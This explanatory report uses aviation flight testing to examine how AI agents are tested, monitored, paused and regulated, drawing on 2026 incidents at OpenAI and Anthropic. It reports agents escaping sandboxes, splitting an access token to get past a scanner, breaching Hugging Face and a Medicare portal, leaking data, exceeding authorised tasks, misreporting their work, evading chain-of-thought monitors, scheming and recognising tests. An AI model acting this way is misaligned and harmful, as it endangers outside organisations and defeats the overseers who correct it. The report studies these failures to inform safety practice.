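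GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of that level. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the model found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some building blocks for an attack, but did not combine them into a working one. OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time to have its models search for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI began with a small preview at the US government's request, but argued that this process should not become the norm because it kept good tools from the people who needed them, including defenders.

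OpenAI used the preview partly to check whether its safeguards still let people do legitimate work. A safeguard could stop every attack by blocking everyone, so testers have to count false alarms as well as successful attacks.

In August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, its next model, had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) later concluded that Astra had reached it. Experts had watched Astra break out of a protected browser and run commands on the underlying computer, which Sol had not managed. Astra also scored 100 per cent on a public test of exploiting known flaws. OpenAI worried that those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so it built another test from 20 recently disclosed ones. During that test Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws.

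The evidence for releasing such a model concerned both misuse by people and harmful actions by the model itself:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused forbidden cybersecurity requests disguised by jailbreaks | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to break into surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task | 56% | 0% |

The first row is a large improvement, but attackers can try more than once. If ten attempts were independent, at least one would get past Astra's refusals with a probability of

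$$1 - 0.915^{10} \approx 0.59$$

compared with over 99 per cent for Sol. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has further layers behind the refusals, including classifiers and reviews of suspicious accounts. The second row depends on how many tests OpenAI ran. A hundred clean runs, for instance, would be compatible with a true rate of up to 3 per cent.

OpenAI itself judged that these safeguards were sufficient for release. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the rollout began with organisations in a programme called Daybreak Access and was to reach paying ChatGPT users and software developers "in the coming days". Only a small group of testers could initially use the advanced cybersecurity functions.

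OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes an earlier stage, before customers get access. OpenAI's staff could not use Astra until it had passed an alignment evaluation, which tests whether the model stays within its instructions and limits. After release, a monitor checked all of the model's use of outside tools and could stop an action that looked unauthorised.

That monitor relies partly on the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. OpenAI found that Astra could control this text better than Sol and was less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. The company stresses that the conditions were artificial and that Astra broke fewer restrictions overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour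 as Sol. Some of that drop might come from misbehaviour that the monitors missed because they could not read Astra as well as Sol.

A model can evidently behave better in its developer's test but worse in an outside one. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, AISI found that Astra was more likely than Sol in simulations to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, in which an intruder tampers with software that others will install.

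OpenAI had planned to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but it did not pass the company's internal tests. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back and sometimes misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". Mint describes a trade-off behind the failure. OpenAI wanted the model to give up less easily on hard tasks, but a more persistent model is more likely to continue when it should stop and ask.

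The decision is good evidence that OpenAI's staged process can end in a refusal, even for a product with a launch date. It is weaker evidence of how high the standard is, because the company sets the standard, runs the tests and interprets the results.

### Which permissions does an agent get?

Developers and users can widen several of an agent's permissions separately:

| Permission | Example | What a person still controls |
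|---|---|---|
| Reading | The agent searches a company's code and suggests a repair | Every change |
| Acting with approval | It asks before it runs each command | Each command, if the person reads it |
| Acting unattended | It edits and tests the code by itself | The limits set beforehand and the final review |
| Internet access | It downloads software or posts a message | Which sites it can reach |
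| Running for hours | It works through the night | When to look in |

The rows do not simply run from least to most dangerous. An agent that works all night on a computer with no internet connection may be less dangerous than one that works for five minutes with the password to a bank account. Developers often let an agent act unattended only inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of a computer from which it should not be able to reach anything else.

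A middle course between human approval and full freedom is to have a second program approve or reject the agent's actions. OpenAI, which calls this auto-review, tested how models react to a rejection. A model failed if it retried a similar command or looked for a way around the reviewer. Astra never tried to get around the reviewer in these tests.

The longer an agent runs, the more likely it is to do something harmful at least once, even if the risk per action stays the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent does something harmful once in 1,000 actions on average. The chance of at least one harmful action is about 5 per cent in a session of 50 actions and about 63 per cent in an overnight run of 1,000.

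### The model that OpenAI paused and restored

In 2026 OpenAI let some of its staff use a model it had trained to work alone for very long periods. The model had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. Earlier models usually stopped when their sandbox blocked them, but this one often kept trying to get around the restrictions.

The model was once working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had been told to post results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's instructions asked for submissions on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, and the model followed those. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then published its result. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and several later record entries built on the idea. The leak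 was harmless, but it shows that a developer can undo little once an agent has reached the public internet.

In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. A scanner blocked it because its code contained an access token, a kind of password. The model split the token into two pieces and rejoined them when the program ran, so the full token never appeared in the code being scanned. It wrote that it was doing this to get around the scanner. A safeguard that checks one action at a time could easily allow each piece through.

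OpenAI paused internal use of the model. It turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions, because its recall had worsened as sessions grew. It also built a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session until the user reviews it. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misbehavior than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited internal access, and by 20 July had seen no serious evasion in several weeks.

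This is iterative deployment much as OpenAI describes it, with a small group of users, a stop, and a repair before the restart. The replay is weaker evidence than the repair because, as OpenAI acknowledges, the model might not repeat the misbehaviour on a second run, so a clean replay could be luck. The severity ratings also seem lenient. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop on that machine, and it did no damage only because the command timed out first.

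### Users who widen the limits themselves

Developers decide which permissions a product offers, and users often choose how many to switch on. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks for approval of each action by default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent.

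Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that people move from checking every step to watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, since someone who approves each command has less need to interrupt. But people who reach 750 sessions may have been more trusting or more skilled from the start, so the figures don't prove that experience changed them. The interruption rate also doesn't measure how many bad actions went unnoticed.

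The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, before falling back somewhat. The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, which suggests that users and the product changed as well as the models.

Anthropic infers a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It cites Claude Opus 4.5's 50% success rate on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. But that success rate is a poor argument for leaving a model unsupervised, and Anthropic says its measures of what models can do and how much autonomy people give them are not directly comparable. The company also earns more when people use its agents more.

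When customers' own agents acted through Anthropic's programming interface, humans had some involvement in 87 per cent of simple actions but only 67 per cent of those for the most complex tasks. Only 0.8 per cent of all actions appeared irreversible, but that was still about 8,000 in a sample of nearly a million. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic could not see whether a person checked the results later.

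No test director oversees these steps, unlike the developers' own stages. One programmer may turn off approvals after months of checking the agent's work, while another may do so on the first afternoon because the requests are annoying. People can also gain confidence quickly. In a later study of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users spent an average of 20 hours a week with it.

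### Pausing training, and the promise to pause

Developers can also pause development before they have a model to release. Anthropic once pledged to do this if its safeguards were inadequate, in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it wants for increasingly capable models. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

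The argument for the change is that a company that stops alone may let less careful rivals take the lead. But the new condition releases Anthropic from its promise when the race is closest, which is also when it has the most reason to cut corners. The federal rule that requires an aircraft manufacturer to halt unduly hazardous certification flights has no exception for when a competitor is still flying.

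Anthropic paused some work later that year even without such a pledge. In a 31 August post, it reported that it had halted cybersecurity evaluations with outside partners and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, after its models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests.

OpenAI paused some training of its most advanced models, including Astra, for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. During the pause, it improved the isolation of its training computers, expanded monitoring and raised its alignment standards. Smaller work then resumed under stricter controls. OpenAI restarted a large training run on 28 August, once the new requirements were in place, but continued to hold back some smaller experiments. OpenAI decided for itself when the changes were sufficient.

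The next stop came within a month. On 20 September, an agent in training that was meant to work offline reached a public chatbot through a gap in the network controls. According to Mint, the monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but OpenAI did not stop the run for about two and a half hours. The company then halted training, evaluation and work with outside tools for its most powerful models until it had taken further precautions.

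That halt seems to have covered models inside the company but not the products customers were already using. On 29 September, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to Astra's system card, the model's published safety report. The appendix is about a new product called "dots", which are always-on agents that run on Astra.

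## Which parts of the flight-test method carry over to AI, and which do not?

Michael O'Connor, a US Space Force officer and former Air Force flight test engineer, argued in *The Right Stuff for AI* (December 2023) that people who test AI systems should define an envelope and expand it. He based this on how flight-test crews work outwards from the "heart of the envelope". He wrote that an AI system's envelope should cover both where people may use the system and which behaviours are acceptable. He proposed that software could enforce the limits, or at least alert an operator when the system crosses one. He also wanted testers to use realistic tasks and to consider the user as well as the machine.

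O'Connor cautioned that an AI system's envelope may have many more dimensions than an aircraft's, and may keep changing if the system keeps learning. The same input can produce different outputs for reasons nobody can see, so a system may misbehave well inside its limits. He left open whether this comes from the nature of AI, a lack of measuring instruments or aviation's decades of extra practice. He also noted that developers can repair software much faster than a manufacturer can rebuild a prototype, and that AI failures had rarely killed anyone, so software companies tolerate more risk. He added that a limit that usually keeps people safe may not always do so.

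### An envelope for agents

Task length is the closest equivalent AI agents have to an aircraft's speed, a single number that shows how far a test has gone. In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, Zack Korman, the head of an AI security firm, warned that the risk rises dramatically when someone gives an agent a long, difficult task and walks away. But an hour of tidying a spreadsheet is much less dangerous than an hour of administering a hospital's network. Users are also easy to count, but the count doesn't show whether one of them is a criminal.

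Permissions are even harder to put on a scale. An agent that can read private files may be harmless, and so may one that can send messages, but an agent that can do both can leak the files. Ten on-or-off permissions give 1,024 combinations, and each additional permission doubles the number. Test crews also deal with combinations of speed, altitude, load and weight, but they can usually use physics to estimate what happens between two tested points, and nobody has a similar theory for permissions.

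Developers can still write the limits down. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, define an "operational envelope" with five parts, which they illustrate with an agent that looks for money laundering:

| Part | What it specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | What the agent may do | Flag a payment or file a report, but not approve a loan |
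| Domain | Which subjects it may reason about | Money laundering, customer identity and sanctions |
| Safety properties | What must hold at every step | The agent never tells customers that it has reported them |
| Governance rules | Which regulations apply | US rules on reporting large and suspicious payments |
| Autonomy level | How independently it may act | It acts within its limits and asks when unsure |

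At the lowest of the four autonomy levels, the agent only makes suggestions. At the second it proposes a plan for a person to approve, at the third it acts within limits but asks when unsure, and at the fourth it acts alone inside the envelope and reports afterwards. Each higher level requires more test scenarios and a higher pass mark, much as each stage of a flight programme requires more evidence. In the proposed implementation, an agent that passes at least 95 per cent of its scenarios is approved, one that passes between 80 and 95 per cent needs a person's approval, and one that scores below 80 per cent is blocked.

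These pass marks are far below aviation's standards. An approved agent could fail one scenario in twenty. Each test suite in the study had 30 scenarios, so even a perfect score would leave an upper bound of 10 per cent on the failure rate by the $3/n$ rule. Tuan and Sanyal acknowledge that they have not calibrated the pass marks against real incidents and that no agent in their pilot reached 95 per cent. The scenarios also covered on average only 48.3 per cent of 125 legal requirements, while the framework requires 95 per cent. Tuan founded the company that develops the platform, though the paper reports unfavourable results as well as good ones.

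Their example from a Vietnamese bank illustrates O'Connor's point about misbehaviour inside the limits. An agent on trial there stayed within its permissions and handled 27 new customers correctly, but it missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a misconfigured rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names.

Often the system also has to estimate whether an action is permitted at all. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes that an agent act freely inside its envelope, ask at the boundary, and stop or refer the matter to someone when outside it. Because many limits depend on interpreting ordinary language, the agent may take action $a$ only if

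$$\Pr(\text{all conditions for } a \text{ hold}) \ge \alpha(R(a))$$

where $R(a)$ is the severity of the action and $\alpha$ a required level of confidence that does not fall as severity rises. With invented thresholds of 90 per cent for drafting an email and 99.9 per cent for making a payment, an agent that is 97 per cent sure may write the draft but must ask before it pays. The weakness is the 97 per cent. An airspeed reading can be wrong too, as Bombardier's crew found, but engineers can calibrate the instrument. It is much harder to check a model's confidence about what its user meant.

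*AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for organisations that use agents, adds that an envelope must cover simultaneous actions, the order of actions and their total effect. An agent that may refund $100 to a customer could pay out $100,000 if it made a thousand refunds at once. The XQ-58A's command limiters had a similar gap because they checked each command separately. *AI-GRACE* concludes that the organisation should not deploy the agent if no acceptable envelope remains.

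This is easier when the agent has a narrow job. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) suggests that testers first specify a bounded mission and then tie their confidence to one role, such as advising or planning. For such a role, developers can build a useful envelope from enforced limits. But they still can't calculate how far the agent is from danger, and that calculation is what makes an aircraft's envelope useful for choosing the next step.

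### Predicting the next step

The evidence that developers can predict the next step is strongest when that step is an increase in the number of requests a model answers. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions in reply to one request in a million. A test of 10,000 requests has about a 1 per cent chance of producing even one such answer, but a billion requests in service would produce about 1,000.

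In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast such failures from a small test. For each request, they estimated the probability that the model would produce the harmful behaviour. The highest probabilities in a sample rose predictably as the sample grew, so they could extrapolate to larger numbers of requests. The forecasts worked for behaviours that included helping with dangerous chemistry and seeking power. They held across up to three orders of magnitude, so a developer could use a test of 10,000 requests to forecast the risk across 10 million.

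This resembles predicting what will happen over many more hours at a speed the crew has already flown. It doesn't predict what the model will do with a new tool or what the next model will do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that agents' behavior may be hard to anticipate before deployment, partly because they plan over many steps and interact with one another. It also notes that there are fewer established technical practices for testing and deploying agents than for other stages of their development and use.

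Even a crude prediction would help, however. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that a sandbox blocks 3 forbidden actions in 100 two-hour sessions. If the hourly rate stays the same, the team should expect 12 in 100 eight-hour sessions. If it counts 30, something about long sessions makes the agent attempt forbidden actions more often, and the team should find out what before it tries a whole night. Gulfstream had far better theory and still lost a crew, because its engineers explained away the difference between prediction and measurement. An AI team will find that harder to do if it writes down its prediction beforehand. But the team can't work out from these counts whether the agent becomes dangerous after 10 hours or 50, whereas a flutter engineer can at least estimate the speed at which damping will reach zero.

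### Early warnings

When damping falls slowly, a crew can stop before anything breaks. The equivalent for AI would be a rise in small violations before a serious one, and developers have many violations to study. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. According to TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, OpenAI called its agents' July attack on Hugging Face a "warning shot".

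In June, before the Hugging Face attack, another OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after the attack prompted a review of billions of evaluation and training runs. The milder failure came first, as a flight tester would hope, but OpenAI noticed it only after the more serious one.

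The June breach would have been a less informative warning than falling damping, even if OpenAI had noticed it in time. A breach shows that an agent will go past a barrier, but not how bad the next breach will be, because much of the harm depends on what lies behind the barrier. That was mostly aggregate health statistics in June and a company's working servers in July.

Flutter can also begin within a few knots, without damping first falling enough to give useful warning. Flight testers respond with better models, smaller steps and faster monitoring, and AI developers can do the same. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI now monitors models in training in real time, with an alarm that goes off if a model interacts with the internet in an unintended way. This let OpenAI tell the state of New South Wales about another incident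 within 48 hours, compared with nearly three months for the Medicare portal. But stopping the agent matters more than reporting the incident, and OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the agent in the September incident described earlier.

### Stepping back

A pilot who feels a vibration can slow down and, if nothing has broken, soon be back at a speed the crew has already tested. The developer of a hosted model can remove a permission, return users to an older version or switch the model off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. This can be quicker than grounding a fleet, because the developer controls every copy.

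The developer may not have to stop the system completely. Hobbs and colleagues argue that, for spacecraft, safeguards that correct a command are better than a "safe mode" that in effect ends the mission, and that such safeguards let testers work near the limits, where testers learn most. Similarly, a developer might let a general-purpose agent keep reading and drafting but block it from sending anything.

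Switching a model off prevents further actions but doesn't undo earlier ones. During the July incident, some agents copied private evaluation data into a public dataset, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. Anyone who had downloaded the data could keep it after OpenAI stopped the agents.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it cannot step back to narrower access. As with GPT-2, it can't recall the copies, monitor their use or make anyone install a repair. A regulator can ground an aircraft type because every aircraft has a registration and an owner, but copies of a file have neither. Supporters of open models reply that publication lets outsiders study a model and fix its faults, and for a weak model that benefit may well outweigh the risk. For a stronger one, a developer should widen access while it still hosts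 the model, and publish the weights only if it would accept the worst use that anyone might later find.

### Who is exposed

Flight-test crews accept the risk of a test, and regulators keep other people away from it. But several AI tests in 2026 reached organisations that did not know they were involved.

The Hugging Face incident took place during OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations. According to IBTimes UK, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and exposed limited private data and credentials for its internal messaging system. An internal research prototype did most of this, and agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI said that customer data and services were unaffected. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI detected unusual activity on its own side on 19 July and disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

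At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations (Mousicos, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*). These incidents also happened during cybersecurity evaluations. In August, CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) reported further unauthorised actions during such tests by agents running on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

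The agent in the Australian case was researching spending on medicine, not doing a cybersecurity task, when it entered the Medicare portal on 18 June. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no evidence of access to patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

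According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), OpenAI learned of the Medicare breach in August but did not tell the government until 10 September, 84 days after it happened. It did so by emailing a publicly available address. On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry and said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, and that the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email.

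A test area protects people on the ground because an aircraft needs time and fuel to leave it. Distance gives no such protection on a computer network, where one open connection can put thousands of organisations within an agent's reach. According to TechRadar, the boundary described in the agents' instructions in these incidents differed from the one the technology enforced.

OpenAI could fairly reply that nobody was hurt and that better isolation can prevent a repeat. An aircraft that breaks up over a town is far worse than a program that reads some statistics. But regulators restrict where test aircraft fly because of what could happen, even if most flights over a city would harm nobody. AI developers can adopt the principle that bystanders should not bear the risk of a test. They have to use containment instead of distance, though, and their containment failed repeatedly in 2026.

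### Updates and frozen configurations

Tuan and Sanyal propose a stricter rule for agents than aviation's frozen-configuration rule. Their certificate applies to one combination of code, model version and industry description, and changing any of the three invalidates it.

An experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, supports such a rule. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes how they trained models not to scheme, meaning to secretly pursue goals that their developers did not intend. In tests designed to elicit such behaviour, OpenAI's o4-mini secretly broke rules or deceived people in 8.7 per cent of cases before the training and 0.3 per cent afterwards. After further training to improve abilities such as coding, the rate rose to 0.8 per cent, and the model treated the rules slightly more as suggestions.

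The rate was still less than a tenth of the original, so most of the improvement remained. But the result makes it harder to decide which tests to repeat after an update. An aircraft engineer can usually show that new brakes don't affect how the wing stalls, and so doesn't have to repeat the stall tests. Training on coding slightly weakened honesty, even though the two seem just as unrelated. AI developers therefore have more reason than aircraft manufacturers to repeat every test.

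Requiring a new assessment for each update could make certificates useless for products that change often. If a full assessment took four weeks and the developer updated the model every two, no version would have a valid certificate while it was current. But computers can run many of the tests overnight, and a developer can keep the old version in service while it checks the new one. The speed of software repairs, which O'Connor counted as a difference from aviation, also makes retesting easier. The 737 MAX shows the danger of relying on an assessment of an earlier version. So the rule carries over, provided developers accept slower updates for their riskiest products.

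### Systems that can recognise a test

A language model may detect that it is being tested and change its behaviour, whereas an airframe responds to a given load in the same way whether or not it is being tested.

Apollo Research and OpenAI counted how often models explicitly reasoned about being evaluated:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| o3, anti-scheming training | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| o4-mini, anti-scheming training | 0.9% | 5.5% |
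| Experimental model, training for capabilities only | 2.0% | 20.6% |

The last row compares an early and a late version of a model from the same training run, which included no safety training. A model's awareness of tests can therefore grow simply because its developer makes it more capable.

The researchers also altered o3's reasoning about being tested and found that such reasoning made it less likely to act covertly. Part of the training's benefit might therefore disappear in real use. However, the awareness of testing that o3 stated in its reasoning can't explain most of the benefit. Its rate of covert actions fell by 12.6 percentage points, from 13 to 0.4 per cent. Even if every response that mentioned a test would otherwise have been covert, that would account for only about 4.5 of those points. Unstated awareness could account for more, but it is much harder to measure.

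Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked inside six models with public weights for signs that they recognise when they are being tested. Using the models' internal activity, a simple classifier could tell test questions from ordinary conversations better than chance. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness, and the classifier's scores barely predicted which answers would. The classifier may partly have detected the style of exam questions, so its success is weaker evidence of awareness than it first appears. Heidari and colleagues also mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

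*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or real use. The researchers measured the chance that a model would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families did best. The researchers treat these scores as an upper limit, because a model that recognises a test when asked may not think about it while working. This reading assumes the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked.

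A model that mistakes a real environment for a simulation can also be dangerous, because it may do things it would avoid if it expected real consequences. According to TechRadar, testers in some of the 2026 incidents had told models that they were in a simulation when the models could reach the internet.

Developers can make tests more realistic by taking a real conversation, removing the last answer and letting the new model write its own. Li and colleagues found that this has limited benefit, because even after they replaced the last nine messages, the models' verdicts still depended on which model had written the original conversation. The better remedy is to keep monitoring the system in real use, where its behaviour matters whether or not it suspects a test.

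### Attackers

Some users of an AI model search for its weakest point, unlike the gusts an airliner meets in service. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that other people might do deliberately what OpenAI's agents had done by accident.

Attackers make failure rates measured before release unreliable. Suppose one request in a million gets past a model's safeguards. Ordinary users would rarely find it, but an attacker can search for it and publish it. Everyone who wants to misuse the model can then send that request, and the failure rate among them approaches 100 per cent. The $3/n$ rule fails here because conditions after release no longer resemble the tested ones.

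Airliners face hijackers too, but airlines rely on locked cockpit doors and passenger screening to stop them, and nobody expects a flight test to show that these measures work. For AI models, attacks have to be part of the main test, as they were for Fable 5. Testing with attacks fits the cycle of testing and correction, but it doesn't produce a limit that stays safe, because attackers keep learning after the tests end.

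### When proof should come first

Aircraft manufacturers learn about a new design through test flights that endanger only a few people, and they must show that the design meets the rules before it carries the public. AI developers also test before release, but they keep discovering basic facts about a model's behaviour while the public uses it. The aviation industry also learns some things in service, as it did with longer diversion times for twin-engine airliners, but those airliners had already met the rules for ordinary flights.

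Several proposals for AI agents move towards aviation's practice of demonstrating safety before widening limits. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) describes four stages, from agents that only advise to agents that act more independently within limits that others can audit. Each move to the next stage should depend on demonstrated reliability rather than assumed readiness. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* recommends stricter criteria for releasing, updating and withdrawing agents as their autonomy and the sensitivity of their work increase.

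For many uses, releasing a system and learning from the public is better than testing it longer first. O'Connor noted that a system that picks a dinner recipe needs less scrutiny than one that makes life-or-death medical or military decisions. A bad recipe harms few people, the user notices it, and the developer can correct the model. Months of extra testing would delay a useful product and still miss failures that appear only among millions of requests.

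A simple comparison shows when this changes. Further testing before release is worth the delay if

$$\Delta p \times H > C$$

where $\Delta p$ is the amount by which the testing lowers the probability of a serious failure, $H$ is the harm from that failure and $C$ is the cost of the delay. Suppose a delay costs $1 billion, an invented figure. If the worst failure would cost $10 million, no test could justify the delay. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misbehaving agents could be capable of taking over the internet, with losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. His forecast may be wrong, but if $H$ were $200 billion, testing would be worth the delay if it lowered the probability by more than half a percentage point.

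The calculation works only if the tests can find the failure, so a model that recognises tests makes $\Delta p$ smaller. The developer then needs limits that hold however the model behaves, which the Air Force testers tried to provide for their neural networks. A developer that decides alone is likely to test too little, because it bears much of the loss from a delay while outsiders would bear much of the harm from a failure.

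The aviation order is better once a single failure could seriously harm people who are not users, and switching the model off would not undo the harm. Agents that can break into well-protected systems without help have reached that point. OpenAI and Anthropic partly accept this, since they withhold their models' most advanced cybersecurity functions from the public. But the 2026 breaches happened during the companies' own tests and research runs. Developers therefore need to show that containment works before they test these agents, not only before they release them.

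| Element | Flight testing | AI systems | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A measurable envelope | Crews measure speed, altitude and load | Developers can list and enforce permissions, but have no common scale | Partly, and best for narrow jobs |
| 2. Predicting the next step | Engineers calculate the response at each test point | Forecasts work for more requests of the same kind, much less for new tools or models | Partly |
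| 3. Early warning | Damping often falls first, though flutter can arrive suddenly | Small breaches may come first, but do not show how bad the next will be | Weakly |
| 4. Stepping back | The crew slows down | Developers can withdraw hosted models, but not published weights or leaked data | For hosted models only |
| 5. Who is exposed | Mainly a crew that has accepted the risk | Tests have reached outside organisations without their knowledge | The duty does, but containment has to replace distance |
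| 6. A fixed test article | The manufacturer freezes the configuration | Updates are frequent and can weaken unrelated behaviour | Yes, with more retesting |
| 7. The same behaviour in tests and use | The airframe cannot recognise a test, and gusts do not look for weak points | Models can recognise tests, and attackers search for gaps | No |

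## Should AI systems have an equivalent of the experimental certificate?

Most proposals for aviation-style regulation of AI copy the type certificate rather than the experimental certificate that comes before it. They therefore focus on the release of a finished model, but the breaches of 2026 happened earlier, while OpenAI and Anthropic were still finding out what their models would do.

### Proposals that copy the type certificate

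In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei called on the United States to model AI regulation on agencies like the FAA. He had previously supported laws that only required developers to disclose their tests and report incidents, because nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take. He thought Mythos Preview had changed that. He proposed that a qualified third party test the largest models for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of control, and for the ability to automate research that could make those risks worse. He also wanted the government to be able to block or reverse a release on any of these four grounds, with protection against political favouritism.

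The detailed framework Anthropic (2026) published with the essay is milder than the comparison with the FAA suggests. It covers developers whose models take more than $10^{25}$ calculations to train and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would publish a risk report at least every six months, and an independent evaluator would review it. In one of the options Anthropic offers lawmakers, a government agency could seek fines, stop a developer from releasing further models and, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. It could do this if the reports were missing, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or if the assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe.

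Under this option, a developer could release a model unless the agency blocked it, whereas an airliner may not carry passengers until the FAA approves it. The power to block a release is closer to the FAA's power to ground an aircraft than to type certification. Anthropic has a good reason for starting there because, as it acknowledges, a mature industry of independent evaluators does not yet exist.

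The framework's reporting rule would also miss some of the incidents of 2026. Developers would have to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, but loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face or the Medicare portal. Another clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only where this demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which lawyers could dispute at length.

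*Certified Safe* (2024) follows the FAA's process much more closely. Its imaginary regulator, the Federal AI Administration, oversees every model that takes more than $10^{26}$ calculations to train, and the developer needs approval to move from each phase to the next:

| Phase | What the developer does | What opens the next phase |
|---|---|---|
| Ideation | Discusses the design with the regulator | A report of the planned computing power |
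| Before training | Describes the model, its training, its safeguards and the security of its data centres | A Training Authorization |
| Training | Trains the model and plans the safety tests | An agreed list of requirements, a test plan and the finished model |
| Showing compliance | Runs the tests and argues that the model meets each requirement | A deployment card |
| After release | Reports incidents and repeats some tests | None: the regulator inspects, and can fine the developer or suspend or revoke the certificate |

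The Training Authorization contains the requirement most like envelope expansion. The developer must predict how capable the model will be at several points during training, with a tolerance around each prediction. In an invented example, the developer expects the model to solve 40 to 50 per cent of a set of problems halfway through training. If the model solves 65 per cent, the developer has to revise its later predictions and may need stronger security. In an extreme case, the regulator can pause the training.

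Compliance testing would also follow the practice of the FAA, whose own pilots repeat some of the manufacturer's flights. The regulator would have full access to the model and repeat a sample of the developer's experiments, preferably without revealing beforehand which ones. The deployment card would then list the permitted uses, and every other use would be illegal. A developer whose model failed one requirement could narrow the planned use instead of changing the model, which would avoid repeating many of the tests.

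The list of requirements is the weak point. *Certified Safe* gives two examples from aviation. A twin-engine airliner must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 per cent at a certain point after take-off, and its emergency lights must work for at least 10 minutes. Anyone with the right instruments can check both. A requirement that an AI agent never look for a way out of its sandbox is just as important, but no test of reasonable length could show that the agent meets it.

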